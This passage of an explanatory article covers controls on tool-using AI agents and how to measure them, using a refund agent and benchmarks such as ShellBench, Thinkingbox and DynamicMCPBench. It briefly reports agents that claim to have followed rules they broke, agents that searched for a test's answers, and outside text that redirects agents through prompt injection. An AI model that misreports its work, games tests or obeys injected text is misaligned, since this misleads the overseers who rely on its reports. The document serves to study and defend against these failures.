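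MENTOR's results also depend on the quality of the models that translate the manual and do the labelling. On the operations tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 had translated the manual, but on 34% with either of two other translators. In the fictional clinic, the same agent scored 80% when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. With small open models that had no special training, it scored 2% to 7%, which is worse than with no check at all. MENTOR also doesn't check what the agent writes to people, so a shop could use it to control refunds but not to stop the agent from promising one. Anand and colleagues don't consider it suitable for jobs that involve conversation.

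### Delaying the side effects and reading the logs

The shop can also allow a call but keep it from taking full effect. In a dry run, the tool returns a preview and changes nothing. The agent can save messages as drafts, and the shop can hold refunds in a queue for an hour. Claude Code skips its second-model check for edits inside a project because version control lets people review them.

A queue also lets somebody examine many runs together. Ten refunds to one customer may each look reasonable alone but suspicious side by side. However, customers wait longer, and if nobody reads the queue, it only delays mistakes. Staging also can't help once private information has reached the wrong person.

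Logs show what happened after any delay is over. They should record who requested each action, what it affected, whether the harness allowed it, and why. The harness should write the logs, since agents sometimes claim to have followed rules they broke.

Reading logs carefully is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reviewed a coding agent's work. They readily found defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones, and they remained highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned view of the agent's steps helped 12 participants find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also increased false confidence. A skipped policy check is a silent defect, so the shop should have a program search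 the log for refunds without a favourable check on the same order, and give people only those cases to read.

### Text that can change the plan

All these controls matter more when the agent reads text from outsiders. A model receives its instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one long text, and it has no fully reliable way to treat some of it purely as information. If an e-mail or web page contains a sentence worded like an instruction, the model may act on it. This can happen even when the writer isn't hostile, as it did when the OpenAI model followed a benchmark's call for a public post.

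One defence is the plan-then-execute method, provided the model writes the plan from the trusted request before it reads any outside text. Text that the tools return can then supply values for the planned calls, but it can't add a call, remove one or change the order. In the shop, the plan would contain the five refund calls, with the payment made only if the policy check passes, and nothing a customer wrote in the complaint could remove that check.

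Text from outside can still supply a wrong value, such as another person's e-mail address. CaMeL, a system that Liu describes, therefore takes the plan from the user's request and also attaches to each value a limit on where it may go. Pandey and colleagues assessed CaMeL from its published design, without running it, and concluded that it covers five of their eight kinds of combined failure. One of the three it misses is a series of disclosures that exceed a limit only when added together.

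The agent loses some of the flexibility that makes it useful. If the customer wants a replacement, or the parcel held three orders, a fixed refund plan has no suitable step. The planner can include branches for cases it foresees, but for anything else the agent has to stop or ask. Letting it write a new plan after reading the complaint would bring back the original risk. The loss may be small for well-defined look-ups, where Otani and colleagues found that full plans were about as accurate as choosing one call at a time. It is probably larger in customer service, where the next step often depends on what the customer wrote.

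A less restrictive approach keeps the agent flexible and screens what it reads. Claude Code's automatic mode adds a warning to suspicious text and then separately checks the resulting tool calls. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios each run ten times, no attempt to redirect the three Claude models succeeded with automatic mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much the screening adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own automatic review reduced the success rate of such attempts from 19.03% to 5.83%. Screening makes outside text less likely to change the sequence, whereas a fixed plan rules this out by design.

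## Measuring whether the agent composes tools well

Since an agent's final report may be false, a shop that wants to measure its refund agent needs test cases and its own record of what happened in each. A sound test takes six steps:

1. Write requests the way customers do, without naming any tools. "My lamp arrived broken" leaves the agent to find the sequence, while "look up my order, check the policy and refund me" gives most of it away. For some requests the right result should be no refund, and some should resemble those in Unfinished-Bench, where the agent can't finish without breaking a rule.
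2. Start every run from the same copy of the shop's records, with tools that can't reach real customers or bank accounts. If a refund from one run is still in the records, the next run is a different test.
3. After the run, check that the records contain the changes the request called for, such as a refund on the right order.
4. Compare everything else with the starting copy to find changes nobody asked for.
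5. Search the trajectory for broken rules, such as a refund with no earlier favourable policy check on the same order.
6. Repeat each case several times, because a model can choose different calls for the same request.

The second step should also keep the agent away from the answers. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of whether models or harnesses cause failures, every run gets a fresh environment isolated from the scoring program and from other runs. This precaution is reasonable because the agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for the answers to their test.

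### Scoring three refunds

Suppose the customer whose lamp broke (order 9023) also bought a kettle (order 9031), and the shop's rules would allow a refund on either. The reference solution is the familiar sequence of five calls on order 9023. Three runs differ from it:

- Run A makes the five calls but also calls `get_refund_status` before paying, in case a colleague has already refunded the lamp.
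- Run B leaves out `check_policy` and makes the other four calls correctly.
- Run C makes all five calls in the right order but checks and refunds the kettle.

One common score for such runs is tool-selection F1, which compares the tools the agent called with those in the reference. Precision *P* is the share of the called tools that are in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference tools that the agent called. The score combines them:

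F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In run A, *P* is 5/6 and *R* is 1, so F1 is 0.91. In run B, *P* is 1 and *R* is 4/5, so F1 is 0.89.

| Method | Run A: extra status check | Run B: no policy check | Run C: wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tools in the same order as the reference | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Tool-selection F1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Agent reports a refund | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Required changes in the final state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
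| No unwanted changes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Favourable check on the refunded order | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Matching the reference sequence rejects run A, which is the most careful of the three. The shop could list several acceptable sequences, but it would have to foresee all of them. F1 gives run A almost the same score as run B, which broke the rules, and gives a perfect score to run C, which refunded the wrong order. Comparing parameters as well as tool names would catch run C, but it would still reject run A.

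A check of only the final state passes run B, because looking up a policy changes no records. The shop could catch some of these runs by adding cases where the policy forbids the refund, since an agent that skips the lookup would then leave a forbidden payment in the records. But this takes many runs. If the agent skips the lookup 9% of the time and the policy forbids one refund in ten, the final state is wrong in about one run in 110, while the trajectory shows the skipped lookup in about one run in 11.

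Only the last three rows together give the right verdict on all three runs. The other scores can still help a developer see why a run failed. TRAJECT-Bench, a benchmark from 2025, scores tool choice, parameters and order separately from the final answer, and its tasks include both independent tool calls and chains of dependent ones. Such scores help a developer distinguish an agent that confuses similar tools from one that picks the right tools but gives them bad parameters.

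### Thinkingbox: comparing the records

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies the final-state method to 507 tasks in a test environment called Thinkingbox. The tasks take place at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. Each company has its own databases and a written policy of up to 3,684 words. A language model plays the customer or employee. It opens with a fixed request and gives other facts only if the agent asks for them.

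After each run, a program compares the database with the one correct end state. The agent can use any sequence of tools to get there, but the run fails if the database has a wrong value, a missing record or an extra one. In 30 tasks, a second model also judges the final message, for instance on whether it reveals confidential information about a hotel.

To find out what simpler tests would miss, Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs by 12 models:

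| What a simpler test would require | Failed runs it would accept |
|---|---|
| A normal ending with a final message | 84.9% |
| The same, plus at least one call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The same, plus no error in the last tool result | 67.2% |

Most failures would therefore look like finished work to someone who saw only the conversation and a list of successful calls. In the database comparison, 43.3% of the failed runs had an unintended effect and 25.4% lacked an intended one. Many runs had more than one kind of fault, so these shares overlap.

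Run B shows the weakness of this method. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of calls, so an agent that skips a read-only look-up passes if it still reaches the right end state. In 477 of the tasks, an agent also passes if it makes the right changes but then misinforms the customer about them. Because every task has only one correct end state, the benchmark leaves out cases where two outcomes are defensible, which a complaints department sees every day.

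These gaps matter more if a developer also trains on the scores. Li and colleagues used the same kind of check as a training reward on separate tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. A model trained this way gets the full reward for run B.

### DynamicMCPBench: checking effects along the way

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, score what happens during a run without requiring one exact sequence. Their software builds the tests from real MCP servers:

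1. A language model looks at the tools on a server and writes a realistic goal.
2. An agent pursues the goal on the live server, and the harness records the run.
3. If the run succeeds, another model turns it into a list of required effects and a request with the tool names removed.
4. A program checks the original run against that list and discards the task if anything is missing. It rejects about a quarter of the tasks.

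Each required effect on the list is either a call to one of a set of interchangeable tools or a value that must appear in a result. The list fixes the order of two effects only if one depends on the other. It can also include forbidden effects, such as deleting the wrong record, and a run fails if it causes any of them.

Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers, with 50 tasks for each of 15 kinds of difficulty. A task counted as solved only if the model passed it in all three attempts. Each model solved between 7% and 51% of the tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model.

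Success fell as the chain of dependent calls grew longer, from 39% for one or two tools to 23% for three or four and 13% for five or more. METR's time horizons show a similar decline. Part of the drop from 39% to 13% could come from the scoring, because a longer task has more required effects, and the list of those effects might contain more errors.

In this test, the harness gave the models the tools they needed, mixed with others they didn't need. When the models had to find the same tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by another 16 to 23 points.

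In the refund example, this method would fail run B if the recorded run had included the policy check, because the check would be on the list of required effects. It would probably pass a run that paid before checking the policy, unless somebody had specified by hand that payment depends on the check, as with the scheduler and the training reward.

The method can also penalise run A. To give every model the same conditions, the harness answers tool calls from the recorded run instead of the live server. If the recorded run never called `get_refund_status`, that call returns an error, and a careful agent might reasonably stop there. Kamiński and colleagues accept this limit to keep scores comparable. Allowing interchangeable tools helps only a little, since 84.5% of the required tool calls accept just one tool.

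### ShellBench: correct work that fails a safety check

Step five of the procedure requires someone to write down the rules. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) did this in *ShellBench* for 100 everyday jobs, such as replying to a clinic or reconciling freight charges. They grouped more than 10 million requests from users of personal assistants and built tasks around the common kinds. A typical task has a 43-word request and 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Some workspaces also contain phishing e-mails.

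Code scores 10 of the 100 tasks. A language model scores the other 90 by answering 721 yes-or-no questions, 340 about whether the work is right and 381 about whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. They left out one pairing of model and harness, so the total was 53,100 runs.

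GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8%. The agents did the work correctly in 26,151 runs, but 9.9% of those (2,589) failed a safety criterion. The share was similar in an expanded set of results with 19 models, at 11.2% (4,560 of 40,871). It ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash, so two agents that do equally correct work can differ a lot in how often they fail a safety criterion.

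The 9.9% mixes dangerous advice with incomplete answers. In the freight task, 40.3% of the submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost money. In another task, 79.5% failed a criterion about keeping a child's school pickup covered, but an answer could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. Six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks meant for public release can also be failed by omission.

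Omitted information had an even larger effect on one of the correctness scores. In a task about choosing a restaurant, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right one, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the note didn't name the files behind the decision on budget and timing. The user had asked for those files, so the criterion is fair, but the benchmark scores such a note the same as one that recommends a closed restaurant. A shop should record which check failed as well as whether the run passed, because a message without a refund reference is easier to fix than a payment to a stranger.

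### What repeated runs measure

Let θ be the chance that an agent succeeds at a particular task in one attempt. Over *k* independent attempts, two measures use it in opposite ways:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

pass^k = θᵏ

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks. pass@k suits jobs where somebody can try several times and keep the attempt that worked, as a programmer can with code that has good tests. A shop's refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so the shop needs pass^k.

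With more than *k* runs of a task, a developer can use all of them. If *c* of *N* runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *N*. For 18 successes in 20 runs and *k* = 3, the estimate is 816/1,140, or 72%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any three runs include at least one success.

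In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and every time on 48.8%. If its chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, the figures would have been quite different:

| Measure | Same 62.5% chance on every task | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in three | 1 − 0.375³ ≈ 95% | 75.1% |
| Three successes in three | 0.625³ ≈ 24% | 48.8% |

The agent therefore does much better on some tasks than on others. The published averages imply that, in three attempts at each task, it succeeded exactly twice on 14.8% of tasks and exactly once on 11.5%. On the rest, nearly three quarters of the tasks, all three attempts had the same result.

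A developer gains little from more attempts at a task the agent always fails, which probably needs a better tool or clearer instructions. When a task has mixed results, it is worth checking what differed between the runs. However, Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, points out that the model judge scored each run only once, so some of the variation could come from the judge rather than the agent.

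Thinkingbox shows the same thing more precisely, because Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times:

| Model | Average attempt | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed 20 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

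Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus succeeded on every attempt at almost twice as many tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on more tasks. Opus would be the better choice for refunds, and its failures would also be easier to manage. If an agent always fails the same kinds of case, the shop can send those to a person, but it can't predict which customers an occasional failure will affect.

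The last column counts only tasks with 20 successes. For most models, Li and colleagues publish a higher pass^20, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they average (*c*/20)²⁰ over the tasks. That formula gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36. It separates weak models better, since a task with a few failures still scores above zero, but it overstates how often an agent is perfect. Pass^k figures from two benchmarks are comparable only if both use the same formula.

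### How many cases are enough

In the Strands library experiment, the agent with runtime checks passed all 600 runs. That doesn't show that it never fails. If an agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.5%, that is

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

An agent that fails one run in 200 still has about a 5% chance of passing 600 test runs in a row. At the usual 95% confidence, 600 passes with no failures therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, when every run passes, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out is 3 divided by the number of runs. After 600 passes, a shop that processes 1,000 refunds a day could still have five failures a day.

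Even that assumes 600 separate requests, but the experiment had six scenarios, each run 100 times. For any one scenario, 100 passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%. For requests outside the six, the evidence is far weaker. If the agent always failed on 39% of the kinds of request users make, six kinds picked at random would still all pass about 5% of the time, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 5%. Liguori also chose the scenarios to test particular rules, so they aren't a random sample of what library users ask.

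Li and colleagues give a formula that separates these two sources of uncertainty. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

Var = (τ² + *v*/*m*) / *n*

where τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and *v* is the average variation between runs of the same task. Repeating the runs shrinks only *v*/*m*. New tasks shrink both parts.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply a τ² of about 0.147 and a *v* of about 0.088. For an agent like that, 300 runs give very different precision depending on how the developer spends them:

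| How the developer uses 300 runs | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 2.8 points |
| 100 tasks, three times each | 4.2 points |
| 6 tasks, 50 times each | 15.7 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited number of similar tasks. To estimate the overall success rate, the shop should therefore collect as many different requests as it can, preferably a random sample of real ones. It needs to repeat requests to find out whether the agent is consistent, but it could repeat only those where a mistake would do the most harm. To show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of new requests, the shop would need about 300 different requests with no failures.

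For the same reason, the ShellBench ranking of the three leading models is weak evidence about which would do better on other work. They are within 1.1 points of each other, or about one task in 100. Their costs differ far more. An average run cost an estimated $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra, so 300 test runs would cost about $57 and $330 respectively.

### Errors in the scoring program

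Every score so far depends on a scorer that can be wrong. People reviewed all 750 results of one model in DynamicMCPBench and agreed with the scoring program in only 74% of cases. When the program passed a run, they agreed about 95% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from runs that the program failed but the reviewers considered good. The reviewers' agreement with one another about the program's verdicts was 0.76. Kamiński and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that the scoring is reliable, but it doesn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with the program.

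Kamiński and colleagues also rescored the original successful runs and found that 104 of the 750 tasks were inconsistent with their own solution. Without those tasks, every model's score rose by about six points and the ranking stayed the same. Scorer errors like these may do little harm to comparisons between models, but they make the absolute scores unreliable, and a shop deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds needs the absolute score.

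A developer can find many of these errors before testing any agent by scoring runs whose correct verdict is already known. For refunds, these would be the reference run, runs A, B and C, and a run that does nothing. Li and colleagues require their checks to reject a run that does nothing. After the test, somebody should read samples of both the passes and the failures, because reading only the failures would not reveal runs that the scorer wrongly passed.

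The simulated customer can also cause an agent to fail, for example by giving it a made-up order number. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated customer's messages, and the models flagged 6.3% as containing an invented or contradictory fact that could affect the task. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags, so the true rate may be lower. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% to 23.9% depending on which agent the simulated customer was talking to, so the problem may affect some agents more than others. The shop should search failed runs for facts that the customer wasn't supposed to have, and rerun those cases.

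Scores may also depend on who writes the tasks. In DynamicMCPBench, GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks written by models of its own family and 46.4% on the rest. This isn't a general pattern, since the average advantage across all the families that wrote tasks was only half a point. To correct for it, Kamiński and colleagues recalculated every model's score without its own family's tasks, which moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and changed little else.

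### Errors by model judges

A judge model can assess things that code can't, such as whether a reply reveals a private calendar entry. In ShellBench, people checked 278 of the judge's decisions on single criteria and agreed with 89.9%. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the safety failures in the headline figure are the judge's mistakes.

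All-or-nothing scoring compounds such mistakes. If the judge got 2% of its decisions wrong, and the errors were independent, a task with eight criteria would still have at least one wrong decision 15% of the time. Koc and colleagues judged 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. They had no independent human verdicts on whole submissions, so nobody knows how accurate the final scores are. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also graded its own runs.

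The shop can rely less on a judge by using code to check everything that code can check, including amounts, recipients and the order of calls. For the rest, it should ask the judge about one fact at a time and use a judge from a different model family than the agent. If two judgements of the same run disagree, a person should decide.

### Effects of the harness

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. Averaged over 11 models, the five harnesses in ShellBench scored between 42.9% and 45.2%. The choice of harness explained 16.5% of the variation in scores among the five best models. Across all 11 models, it explained only 0.36%, compared with 95.7% for the choice of model, but those models range from very weak to very strong, which makes any other difference look small.

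The choice of harness can have a large effect on a single model's results. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of runs in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness and lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. The ranking of the harnesses also depended on the scoring. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and using outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first. OpenClaw's lead means very little, because it had the highest average by only a hundredth of a point and several of the researchers maintain it.

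Some apparent failures of the agent may be technical faults. In the Pi and Claude Code harnesses, over 13% of Gemini 4 Carbon's runs failed every criterion, probably because they left no files to grade. In the other three, at most 1.3% did. Each of those empty runs also counted as a safety failure, although an agent that delivers nothing hasn't disclosed or paid anything. Excluding them lowers the model's safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%. Koc and colleagues couldn't determine whether the agent, the harness or the infrastructure was at fault.

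A team should therefore count empty runs separately and read a few of them before blaming the model. It should also test the model with the harness, tools and instructions it will use in practice, and retest whenever it changes any of them.
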